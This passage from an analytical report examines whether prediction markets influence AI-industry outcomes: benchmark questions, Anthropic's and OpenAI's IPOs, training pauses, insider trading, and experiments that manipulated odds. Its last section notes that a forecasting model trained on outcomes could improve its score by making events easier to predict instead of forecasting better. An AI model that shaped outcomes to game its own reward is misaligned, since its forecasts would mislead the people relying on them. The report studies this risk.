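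The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). A model that solved 40 of the 41 private problems would score 97.6 percent. The only higher score is 100 percent, so any higher threshold would depend on a single problem. OpenAI's announcement rounds the 97.6 percent score to 98 percent in its introduction, so a question about "at least 98 percent" could resolve Yes or No depending on which part of the page someone reads.

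When the best score is just below the threshold of an open question, a higher effort setting or a better program might be enough to pass it. Neither will raise a score of 6 percent to a threshold of 80 percent.

Arena thresholds work differently because scores there move up and down as votes arrive. Polymarket's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* resolves to the first company to reach that score, even if the score later falls. A company whose model would settle at 1545 could therefore win if chance variation in the votes lifted it to 1550 for a day.

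### Which questions are most exposed

The benchmark questions that developers can most easily influence ask which company will be first on Arena in a few weeks, when the leaders are close and a rival has a finished model. The rival can change the answer by submitting the model a few days earlier, which is much easier than finishing a launch early. Influencing the answer is even easier with style control off, because the developer can also gain points by making the model's answers longer. Questions about scores that a company reports itself are about as easy to influence, unless they specify the effort setting and tools.

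Even so, a forecast may have little influence on these answers. Companies already want to be first, as Meta's 27 private versions suggest, and would try just as hard without a betting market. As with launch dates, odds are more likely to matter if a company learns something about a rival from them, but nobody has documented a case of this.

A forecast is least likely to affect the outcome when an outsider runs a fixed test, the threshold is far from the current best score, and any developer's model can resolve the question Yes. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of passing the threshold before the deadline. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If one developer reads the forecast and holds back its model, the chance falls only to about 94 percent. If the question were about that developer alone, the chance would fall from 50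 percent to zero.

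## Funding, stock-market listings and policy positions

A company can submit a model to Arena regardless of what others expect, but it can be worth $2 trillion only if investors will pay that much, which depends partly on what they think others will pay later. A company's safety policy can also depend on expectations, because managers may agree to pause training only if they believe their rivals will pause too. A published forecast shows investors and managers what others expect, so it could affect the outcome.

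### How a company and its investors agree on a price

In a private funding round, the company and a small group of investors negotiate a *post-money valuation*, the value of the whole company including the new money. It determines how much of the company the investors get:

investors' share = money invested / post-money valuation.

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Global News. The new investors therefore got about 6.7 percent of the company.

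Suppose an AI company wants to raise $20 billion and would accept any valuation above $1.1 trillion, while the investors would go as high as $1.5 trillion. Any valuation in that range would be acceptable to both sides and would give the investors between 1.3 and 1.8 percent of the company. If a prediction market forecasts $1.4 trillion, the company can cite it as what outsiders expect. If the forecast is $1.2 trillion, the investors can do the same. The forecast may also affect people who don't find it convincing, since people's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. But a forecast of $2 trillion wouldn't lead to a deal at that price, because the investors wouldn't accept that valuation.

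An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, has many more buyers than a private funding round. The company and its banks publish a price range and present the company to investors in a *roadshow*. Investors tell the banks how many shares they want and at what price. The company and the banks then choose the final price, and the shares usually start trading the next day. An investor who plans to sell soon has to guess what others will pay, so a public forecast could matter more in an IPO than in a private round.

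A simple model shows what such an influence would do to the forecast's accuracy. Let *V* be the valuation investors would choose from their own information, *F* the public forecast, and *k* the weight they give to the forecast. The valuation is then

(1 − *k*)*V* + *kF*.

If *V* is $1.4 trillion, *F* is $2 trillion and *k* is 0.1, the company ends up worth $1.46 trillion. The forecast is wrong by $540 billion instead of $600 billion, so its influence makes a bad forecast look slightly better. If the forecast equals *V*, the outcome is the same for any *k*, so nobody could tell from it whether the forecast had influenced investors.

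### The odds on Anthropic's valuation

Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO on June 1, and Polymarket opened the market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* on August 19. On September 6, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Polymarket's traders gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A $2 trillion valuation would be 42.6 times the annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in May, whereas investors in the May funding round valued the company at 20.5 times that revenue.

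By early November, traders gave a valuation of $2 trillion or more about an 8 percent chance, down from earlier. They gave 65.5 percent to a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, and 6.5 percent to one between $1.25 and $1.50 trillion. Trading volume had reached $319,365.

Ordinary news is enough to explain the fall. Technology shares were dropping, and Anthropic's filings had revealed steep losses and nearly $900 billion in commitments to buy computing. After a meeting with Anthropic in October, some investors pushed for $1.5 trillion, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*

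On November 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, noted that the top valuation of $1.4 trillion was well short of the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gave a much lower figure for the same price range, probably because it used a different share count. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explained that $1.4 trillion is the fully diluted valuation, which also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options.

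Demand then pushed the price up. By November 17 Anthropic was on course to price its shares at the top of its range or higher, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). The final price was $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They closed at $97, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion.

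Bhuiyan's figures imply about 13.4 billion shares, and Nolan's imply about 17.9 billion. The choice between these two counts changes the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars:

| Share price | With 13.4 billion shares | With 17.9 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $78 (top of the range) | $1.05 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83 (IPO price) | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.49 trillion | $2.00 trillion |
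| $97 (first close) | $1.30 trillion | $1.74 trillion |

At the closing price, the smaller share count puts Anthropic's market value in a range that traders had given a 6.5 percent chance, while the larger count puts it in the range they thought most likely, at 65.5 percent. The same forecast could therefore look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on which shares the resolution criteria include.

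### Why the odds had little power over the deal

The September odds didn't set the terms, since Anthropic's price range was far below $2 trillion. It is harder to tell whether the November odds did. Companies usually sell shares for a little less than they expect them to trade at, so an offer at $1.4 trillion fits well with a first-day value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. But traders who read the same news as the bankers would have reached a similar figure without influencing anyone.

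Professional investors also had much better information than the odds provided. They could question Anthropic's executives and read its accounts, and the banks could see the orders for shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 250,000 times the amount traded in Polymarket's valuation market by early November.

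If investors had relied on that market, its small size would have made manipulation a risk. A 1 percent change in the IPO price was worth about $800 million to the sellers or the buyers, and someone could have moved the odds for a tiny fraction of that amount. Investors therefore had a good reason to ignore the odds.

Securities rules limit how a company can respond to a forecast. Anthropic's announcement states that nobody could sell the shares, or accept offers to buy them, before its registration with the SEC took effect. US law also restricts promotion during this period, so executives who think the odds are too low can't freely publicize the company to raise them. They can still change the terms of the sale, sometimes very quickly. Parekh reports that one set of terms was sent to banks late on the evening before the roadshow began and withdrawn within hours. The final offer was slightly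 smaller and cheaper.

The date is much harder to change. Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, and SEC rules prevented it from starting the roadshow before November 10. FutureSearch added about a week for the roadshow and concluded that Anthropic could realistically set its price on November 18 at the earliest. FutureSearch put the chance of pricing by that date at 10 percent, and its median was November 24. Anthropic kept to the fastest schedule and planned to set the price on November 18, with trading from November 19.

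In early September, Polymarket's traders gave an 88.5 percent chance that Anthropic would list by October 31. It did not, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.78, close to the worst possible score of 1. Anthropic took 24 days from its public filing to its first day of trading. At that speed, it would have had to file by October 6 to list in October. Once that date passed without a filing, an October listing was very unlikely, however high the market's odds.

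Delaying an IPO is easier than bringing it forward. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, and FutureSearch pointed out that with this much its managers could wait rather than accept a poor price. If forecasts affect listing dates at all, low valuation forecasts are more likely to lead a company to delay than high ones are to make it list sooner.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

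OpenAI did wait, but the question about its S-1 in Metaculus's spring tournament was open too briefly to affect the decision. Later markets on the listing stayed open for months. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) compared the odds on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people had traded about $1.24 million on OpenAI's listing by late June.

| OpenAI IPO by | Exchange | Early June | June 24 |
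|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Kalshi | 59% | 24% |
| September 30 | Polymarket | 39% | 15% |
| December 31 | Kalshi | 86% | 64% |
| December 31 | Polymarket | 71% | 53% |

Kalshi and Polymarket give different odds partly because they settle on different events. Kalshi pays out when the IPO is confirmed, for example when the company sets a price or the stock exchange assigns a ticker symbol. Polymarket pays out when the shares start trading, usually a day or two later. That short gap can hardly explain all the disagreement. For Anthropic, Kalshi's traders gave a 60 percent chance of an IPO by September 30, while Polymarket's gave 21 percent.

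On June 29, after the odds had fallen, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. The low odds could have made a delay easier to accept, but the order of events fits equally well with traders having guessed or heard what OpenAI was planning. Altman's reported motive was the valuation, and the odds on the date provide little information about that.

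After Altman paused the listing in September, OpenAI looked for private money instead. It first planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). A week later it was seeking no more than $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments, and OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). By December 1, OpenAI was expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

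A company learns more from investors offering less money than from bettors predicting that they will. A forecast could have mattered earlier, when OpenAI was choosing its first target and had no offers to go by, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Policy positions that need only a statement

A company can change a policy position without raising large sums of money. It can sign a declaration after one meeting, and the declaration may not commit it to anything measurable. It can drop a safety commitment by editing a web page. Delaying training costs more, because expensive computers and staff may have less to do. But outsiders rarely know when training was supposed to start, so a company could present its existing schedule as a delay.

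Questions about safety commitments need especially careful resolution criteria. Suppose a company has promised that thieves will be "unlikely" to steal its model. Anyone can check whether the company has deleted the promise by comparing the old and new versions of the document. But if the company leaves the promise in place and neglects its security, only a leak or an outside audit can settle the question, and people may still disagree about what "unlikely" means. A company worried about forecasts that it will drop the promise can therefore keep the wording while weakening its security.

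In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improving AI systems. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period to slow self-improvement. On November 30, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had echoed Anthropic's call for slower AI development without giving details. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects both reports.

A press statement from OpenAI supporting slower AI development would be enough to resolve "Will OpenAI publicly support slower AI development in 2026?" as Yes. The same statement could not resolve "Will OpenAI commit to a specific delay in 2026?" as Yes, so the answer to the first question can change much more easily.

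AI Forecast Ledger links both announcements to existing forecasts, but these cover when AI will outperform human programmers and when a weak form of general AI will arrive, not whether either company would slow down. Without odds on those decisions, nobody can examine whether the odds moved before the announcements or whether managers could have reacted to the odds.

A forecast about a company's policy position could be self-fulfilling or self-defeating because of its effect on the company's reputation. If forecasters give a 90 percent chance that a company will sign a declaration, refusing will surprise people and attract criticism, so the company may sign to avoid the criticism. If they give a 10 percent chance, signing will attract more attention, so a company that wants credit for caution has more reason to sign.

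Rivals complicate this further. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause training. Compared with carrying on, a company gains *b* if both pause and loses *c* if it pauses alone. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, it should pause when

*qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or *q* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If pausing alone is three times as bad as pausing together is good, *q* has to be above 75 percent. A trusted public forecast that gives each company an 80 percent chance of pausing could then lead both to pause, while a forecast of 20 percent could lead both to carry on. In either case, the forecast would have given each company's actual choice an 80 percent chance, even though the technology was the same.

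This result depends on *a*, what a company gains by carrying on while its rival pauses. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the company does better by carrying on whatever its rival does, and no forecast can change that. If *a* is between 0 and *b*, the necessary confidence rises with *a* and equals *c*/(*b* + *c* − *a*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, it is 75 percent when *a* = 0 and about 86 percent when *a* = 0.5.

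### Market prices as focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. Two friends who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Such an obvious choice is called a *focal point*.

Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a prediction market's price can serve the same purpose. Many people may privately suspect that a candidate is finished, yet do nothing because they don't know whether others agree. When a public price is at 80 percent, everyone can see what traders think and knows that everyone else has seen it too. Donors, journalists and officials can then act on the same number, even if it is wrong.

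Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when four conditions hold:

- the price is public and easy to understand;
- a change in it lasts, instead of reversing within hours;
- the people who see it are trying to coordinate and are uncertain what to do;
- they consider the market credible.

Competing signals, such as polls or expert opinion, weaken the effect, as do disagreements between exchanges. Nechepurenko also expects professionals and the press to react much more than ordinary voters. That pattern would fit AI companies, where a few executives make the decisions.

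To measure whether a price change is likely to influence people, Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index:

VR × (1 − TS) × (1 − HHI).

VR compares price changes over half an hour with those over five minutes. It is above 1 if changes tend to continue and below 1 if they tend to reverse. TS is close to 1 when buying and selling are balanced and close to 0 when nearly everyone trades in the same direction. HHI measures how much of the market a few large traders hold. The index is therefore high when a change persists, most trading goes the same way and many people take part.

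Nechepurenko applied this to Polymarket's odds on the 2024 US presidential election. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June, the price of a Trump victory rose by 11 cents, but only 2 cents of the increase remained four hours later, and the index was about 0.15. After the assassination attempt on Trump in July, the price also rose by 11 cents, but the whole increase lasted, and the index was about 0.68.

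These numbers are rough because Nechepurenko had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was and assumed the same moderate level for each event. More importantly, nobody measured whether donors or officials reacted more to the second price change than to the first. The index also counts one-sided trading as agreement, although Nechepurenko acknowledges that manipulation could cause it in a market with few traders.

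The best evidence for a self-fulfilling effect comes from finance, where the people who watch a price can also act on it immediately. In April 2024, after a report of high inflation, the market's estimate of the chance that the US central bank would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50 to 19.4 percent in a day. Investors and companies used such figures to adjust their prices and protect themselves against losses, but the figures didn't determine what the central bank did.

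A forecast is likely to be self-defeating when it leads the favored side to relax or the other side to work harder. On the day of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, betting markets gave Britain about a 75 percent chance of staying. Some supporters of staying may have decided they didn't need to vote, but the markets could also have been wrong for other reasons, and an outcome with a 75 percent chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time anyway.

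Nechepurenko cautions that the effect of market prices is very hard to separate from other influences. Politicians and donors see polls, private data and news reports at the same time as the prices, and no one can observe what they would have done without the prices. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and Nechepurenko's argument is mainly about when an effect would be possible.

### Applying the conditions to AI companies

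The market on Anthropic's valuation met the first condition, because anyone could read the odds, but it did badly on the others. Its odds of a $2 trillion valuation fell from 60 percent to about 8 percent in two months. Professional investors had bankers, financial accounts and a published price range to guide them, and little reason to trust a market with $319,365 in trading.

Ordinary investors may have been more receptive, since they had no access to private meetings with Anthropic's executives. Parekh reports that the company reserved 20 percent of its offering for them. On the fully diluted count, the first trade valued Anthropic at almost exactly $2 trillion, the number that had been in the news for months. This match is weak evidence that betting markets had made the number a focal point, because by then Polymarket's traders considered $2 trillion unlikely, newspapers had repeated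 the figure far more widely than any betting site, and the shares lost 13 percent before the end of the day.

Nechepurenko also found that the 2024 election market attracted the most attention in the summer, when small trades could still move its price a lot, and became more reliable only later. AI markets can have the same weakness. According to Armani, total trading in Polymarket's market on when Anthropic would go public was only $12,000 in early June and $197,000 three weeks later. A journalist who quoted the odds in early June might have been quoting a price set by a single trader.

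A pause in AI training fits the argument better than a valuation does. Only a few executives have to agree, each may be waiting for the others, and a public commitment takes little time. However, those executives can also state their positions directly. Once Anthropic had called for slower development, OpenAI didn't need a prediction market to learn its rival's position. A forecast would be most likely to influence both companies if it became widely known before either had said anything, because each would still be guessing about the other.

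## Employee trading, and telling foreknowledge from influence

When the odds of a launch rise before it happens, the rise may have encouraged the company to go ahead (influence), or a trader may have known the date (*foreknowledge*). In the case of foreknowledge, the company's decision moves the odds. OpenAI has dismissed one employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, so anyone looking for influence has to rule out foreknowledge first.

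### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

WIRED first reported the dismissal in February 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes its report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, had told employees about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades concerned a launch or whether the employee had any say in what the company did.

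Unusual Whales, a financial data company, has looked for other trades of this kind. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, which shows the address of each trader's wallet but not the owner's name. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. Its criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. An insider who wants to stay anonymous might open a new wallet, make one large bet and never use the wallet again.

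The most striking cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. Other flagged bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman as chief executive, one new wallet bet that he would return and made more than $16,000. His return was probably still undecided then, so even an insider may only have been making a well-informed guess.

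A flag does not prove insider trading. People often first hear about a market when an event is in the news, so honest newcomers also open accounts and bet shortly before a launch. One person could own all 13 wallets, or a single insider's bet could have attracted 12 imitators, because anyone can see the trades. To judge the cluster, a researcher would need to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome, and how many new wallets usually appear in a 40-hour period when no launch is coming.

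Insiders are also rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 10,000 wallets bet on OpenAI events and 20 of them belong to insiders. A screen that catches 90 percent of the insiders and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the others would flag 18 insiders and 50 innocent traders. Only about a quarter of its flags would be right. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Unusual Whales.)

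Researchers who screened all of Polymarket got very different totals depending on what they counted. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), one team flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs with total profits of $143 million. The average profit was about $680 per pair, which many bettors could make by luck. Another team identified 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts, about 0.1 percent, as possibly trading on private information.

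The bets on GPT-5.2 were much smaller than those on the browser. In the week before its release on December 11, 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. The Information found from the trades displayed on the accounts that four of them made over $13,000 in total. The accounts may have belonged to OpenAI employees or their friends. But Altman had already declared a "code red" over Gemini 3, so an outsider could have guessed that OpenAI would respond quickly.

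### Charges against a Google engineer

The evidence in a case at Google is more specific because prosecutors could use the company's own records. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The bets concerned Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of popular searches, not its AI models. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes it as the first such case against an employee of a public company.

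Polymarket's questions included who would be the most searched person on Google in 2025. Google's published list determined the answer, and an internal Google tool showed the data in advance. Spagnuolo, a Google employee, allegedly opened the data at least twice and placed bets shortly afterward, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026). *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million in profit.

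Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. His lawyers didn't flatly deny that he had used internal information, according to another WIRED report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argued that:

- the bets were ordinary gambling and not financial contracts covered by US commodities law;
- the US had no authority over an Italian citizen in Switzerland who used a foreign platform;
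- the information had no commercial value to Google.

The last argument would be harder to make about an AI model's launch date, since a rival could use the date to plan its own launch. The first two arguments would apply to bets on launches as much as to bets on search results.

### What platforms, companies and regulators have changed

Prediction markets used to welcome people with inside information. In 2025, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called it "cool" that the site gave people a financial incentive to reveal what they knew, according to Gizmodo. An insider who buys contracts does make the price more accurate. But other traders lose money to the insider and may stop trading, and companies don't want people to learn their secrets from changes in the odds.

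By February 2026 Kalshi was publicly punishing traders for insider trading. It gave a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine, and reported the case to federal regulators. *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. MrBeast's company then fired the editor. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) reports that in August Kalshi was still trying to prove that it polices insider trading.

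Employers have also tightened their rules, in different ways. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, so an investigator has to work out what the employee knew. Several months before the dismissal, MrBeast's company had barred its staff from trading. A ban on trading is easier to enforce because the employer only has to show that the person placed a bet. Either rule is hard to apply to an employee who tells a friend a release date. In *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, Parisi reports that experts recommend training as well as written policies.

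On November 23, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the US, announced a final rule on how exchanges report their data. From January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to report trades in event contracts much as futures exchanges do, and collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it easier to discover that a trader works for the company being bet on. But the rule may not cover bets like those on GPT-5.2, because a Panama-based company officially runs Polymarket's main platform, which is closed to Americans.

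Courts still have to decide how far the existing law goes. In April 2026, Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army soldier, became the first person federally indicted for insider trading on a prediction market. He allegedly used classified information about the operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make about $410,000 from thirteen trades, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). In October a judge in Manhattan was still considering whether the alleged trades were insider trading.

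### Three explanations for the same odds

The OpenAI dismissal shows that at least one employee of an AI company used these markets and probably had money at stake. The flagged wallets suggest there were others. This matters because a forecast can influence a company's decision only if someone there sees it. But an employee who secretly bets on a launch does so because of the decision, and has no reason to tell the managers who set the date about the odds.

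The odds and the outcome can also move together because traders and managers react to the same public news. If Google releases a strong model, traders may expect OpenAI to respond and OpenAI may decide to do so, without either group paying attention to the other. Each explanation predicts a different order of events, but only influence predicts that changing the odds at random would sometimes change the launch date:

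| Explanation | Order of events | If someone moves the odds at random |
|---|---|---|
| Foreknowledge | The company decides, the odds move, the company announces | The launch date stays the same |
| Influence | The odds move, the company decides, the company announces | The launch date sometimes changes |
| Shared public news | News appears, then the odds and the company's plans change, in either order | The launch date stays the same |

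The order of events can show that a jump in the odds didn't influence a company's decision, but it can't prove that it did. Suppose OpenAI's managers make a final decision on Monday to launch on Friday, and the odds jump from 30 to 90 percent on Wednesday. The jump came too late to influence the decision. If the odds had jumped on Sunday, they might have influenced the managers, but traders might also have guessed correctly what the managers were about to do.

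The later a suspicious bet is placed, the more it looks like foreknowledge and the less evidence it provides about influence. For example, 13 wallets bet on OpenAI's browser in the last 40 hours before its launch. OpenAI had almost certainly chosen the launch date by then, since it would have been preparing its announcement.

A company may not decide on a release date at a single moment. Managers might pick a date a month ahead, confirm it after the safety tests and give final approval on the morning of the release. Suppose an insider bets on the date as soon as managers pick it, and the odds rise to 90 percent. If a safety test then goes badly, the managers might keep the date because people now expect it. The odds would then reflect foreknowledge of the plan and also influence whether the company kept to it.

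*ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a score for how much information leaks into a prediction market. A simple measure of this kind is the share of the total price movement that happens before the news becomes public. If a contract starts at 30 cents, reaches 75 just before the announcement and ends at $1, the share is 45/70, or 64 percent. A high share is a reason to look for insiders, but it doesn't distinguish foreknowledge from influence, because the odds move before the announcement in both cases.

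### An experiment that moved the odds

The most direct test of influence is to move the odds at random and see whether the outcomes change. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi took the first of these steps on Manifold, in an experiment described in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lower it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone. Many of the markets were about AI and the speed of its development.

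The gap between the first two groups was 10 points at the start. Other traders corrected the prices slowly, and the gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. They also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another forecast to compare with the price.

Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets where people could win real money, this time moving prices by 4 points. Prices again moved only part of the way back during the days the researchers tracked them. The bets cost less than $16 each on average, so anyone can cheaply change the odds in a small market. In an earlier racetrack experiment, by contrast, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets and cancelled them before the race, and the effect on the odds disappeared within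 about 20 minutes.

These experiments show that a false price can last long enough for a manager to read it. They don't show that anyone acted on it, because Rasooly and Rozzi measured later prices rather than outcomes. Only 46 of the 817 markets had resolved after 60 days. Among those, the final price was 8.6 points higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down, but the margin of error runs from about −27 to 44 points. Rasooly and Rozzi hadn't expected any effect there, since they assumed that their bets wouldn't influence the events and that these markets would end near 0 or 100 percent regardless. That assumption is reasonable for a small bet on a war or the Oscars.

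All 817 markets were supposed to resolve by the end of 2025, so someone could now compare the outcomes, but the comparison would probably be inconclusive. With about 272 markets in each group and outcomes split almost evenly, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 percentage points. Even if each event's chance had moved by the same 10 points as its odds, the test would fail to detect the effect more than a third of the time.

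Real influence would be much weaker. In the earlier example of a highly exposed question, raising the forecast from 10 to 90 percent made a launch 20 points more likely, or a quarter of a point for each point of the forecast. A 10-point gap in the odds would then change the probability of the outcome by 2.5 points. An experiment would need about 6,300 markets in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. AI companies don't make nearly enough decisions to supply that many, and questions that depend on the same launch would have to go into the same group.

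A 40-point gap would reduce the number to about 390 markets per group. But Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large changes are less convincing, so other traders might reverse them quickly. Deliberately moving the odds that far would also mislead people who rely on them.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated large bets in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. A rich trader with a mistaken belief could shift the price for a while, and the effect was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price instead of their own information. The simulated election moved at random and the price didn't affect it, so the simulation couldn't show whether odds affect outcomes. Smart and colleagues say it is still an open empirical question whether prediction markets affect real elections.

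### Other ways to look for influence

A forecasting site could test whether forecasts fulfill themselves, without misleading anyone, by hiding some of them. Metaculus could choose at random which questions hide the community's forecast from the public until the answer is known. If forecasts tend to fulfill themselves, outcomes should match the public forecasts better than the hidden ones. Forecasters would need to see each other's predictions in both groups, because otherwise the public forecasts might be better only because forecasters had learned from each other. The test would fail for any launch with odds on another site, because the public could still see a forecast there.

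To test whether bets or odds lead companies to launch earlier, researchers could check whether more launches fall just before a market's deadline than just after it. This is better than comparing launches that had public odds with similar ones that didn't, because exchanges tend to open markets on launches that people are already talking about, and companies may be readier to go ahead with those anyway. The deadline should be an arbitrary date, such as December 13, because companies have their own goals for the end of a month or quarter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before that deadline, but a single launch isn't enough to show a pattern.

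Company records could help answer some questions that can't be answered from public data. A launch calendar with dated changes would show whether managers chose the date before or after the odds moved. Meeting notes might show whether anyone mentioned the odds. In the Google case, the alleged sequence of opening a file and then betting is much stronger evidence of foreknowledge than a new wallet is. Equally strong evidence of influence would have to include a record that managers saw the odds, changed the plan and gave the odds as a reason.

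An AI company could also run its own experiment to see whether public odds change managers' minds. Before a planning meeting, each manager would write down the launch date they think most likely. Half of them, chosen at random, would then see the public odds, and everyone would write down a date again. This would take weeks instead of years, because the company wouldn't have to wait for dozens of launches, but it wouldn't show whether the odds affect the launches themselves. The company could test how forecasts from its own model affect managers in the same way.

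### Employees who could change the answer

An employee who has bet on a launch date may be tempted to influence it as well as to use inside information. Delaying a launch is much easier than bringing it forward. If five teams have to finish first, any one of them can hold up the launch, but none can make the other four finish. An engineer who had bet on a delay could report a doubtful fault as serious or take an extra week over a review, and either would look like ordinary caution.

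An employee could profit most from a delay when the launch looks most certain. If the odds of a launch by June 30 are 90 percent, a contract that pays $1 for a delay costs about 10 cents. An employee could buy 10,000 of them for $1,000 and make $9,000 if the launch slipped to July 1. At odds of 50 percent, the same $1,000 would earn only $1,000. A small market might not have enough sellers for the larger bet. The employee would also be risking a well-paid job, but some suspected insiders seem to have taken that risk for a few thousand dollars.

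Employees can influence the answers to some questions through actions even smaller than a delay. If a preview for a few hundred testers counts as a release, the employee who manages the list of testers may be able to decide the answer alone. So may someone who can edit the company web page used as the resolution source.

There is no documented case of an AI company's employee changing an outcome to win a bet. MrBeast's editor worked on the videos that people were betting on, and Van Dyke helped plan the operation against Maduro, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026). Both may have had some control over the outcome as well as knowledge of it, but the accusations against them concern what they knew, not any attempt to change what happened.

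The clearest case of a company's leader settling a bet on purpose happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In October 2025, people were betting on which words its executives would say during a call with investors. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and then read out several of the words. This was influence rather than foreknowledge, because Armstrong saw the market first and then changed the outcome. However, saying a few extra words took almost no effort, while moving the launch of an AI model can be very expensive.

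## What training on these outcomes rewards, and how to change it

When a forecast can influence the event it is about, a forecaster can improve its expected score either by estimating the event's probability more accurately or by making the event easier to predict. Whether training encourages the second depends mainly on when the answer was settled and how the training program compares forecasts.

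### How a model learns from outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket that had already resolved. For each question:

1. A program picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close.
2. It collected news headlines from before that date and gave them to the model with the question.
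3. The model reasoned its way to a probability, and did this several times (four in the main version).
4. Each forecast *f* earned a reward of −(*f* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher is better.
5. The program adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind its better forecasts more likely.

The model saw each question only once, in date order. A second pass would have taught it how particular events ended instead of how to forecast. On 1,265 later questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. That version had also trained on 100,000 machine-written questions, and it combined seven answers to each test question.

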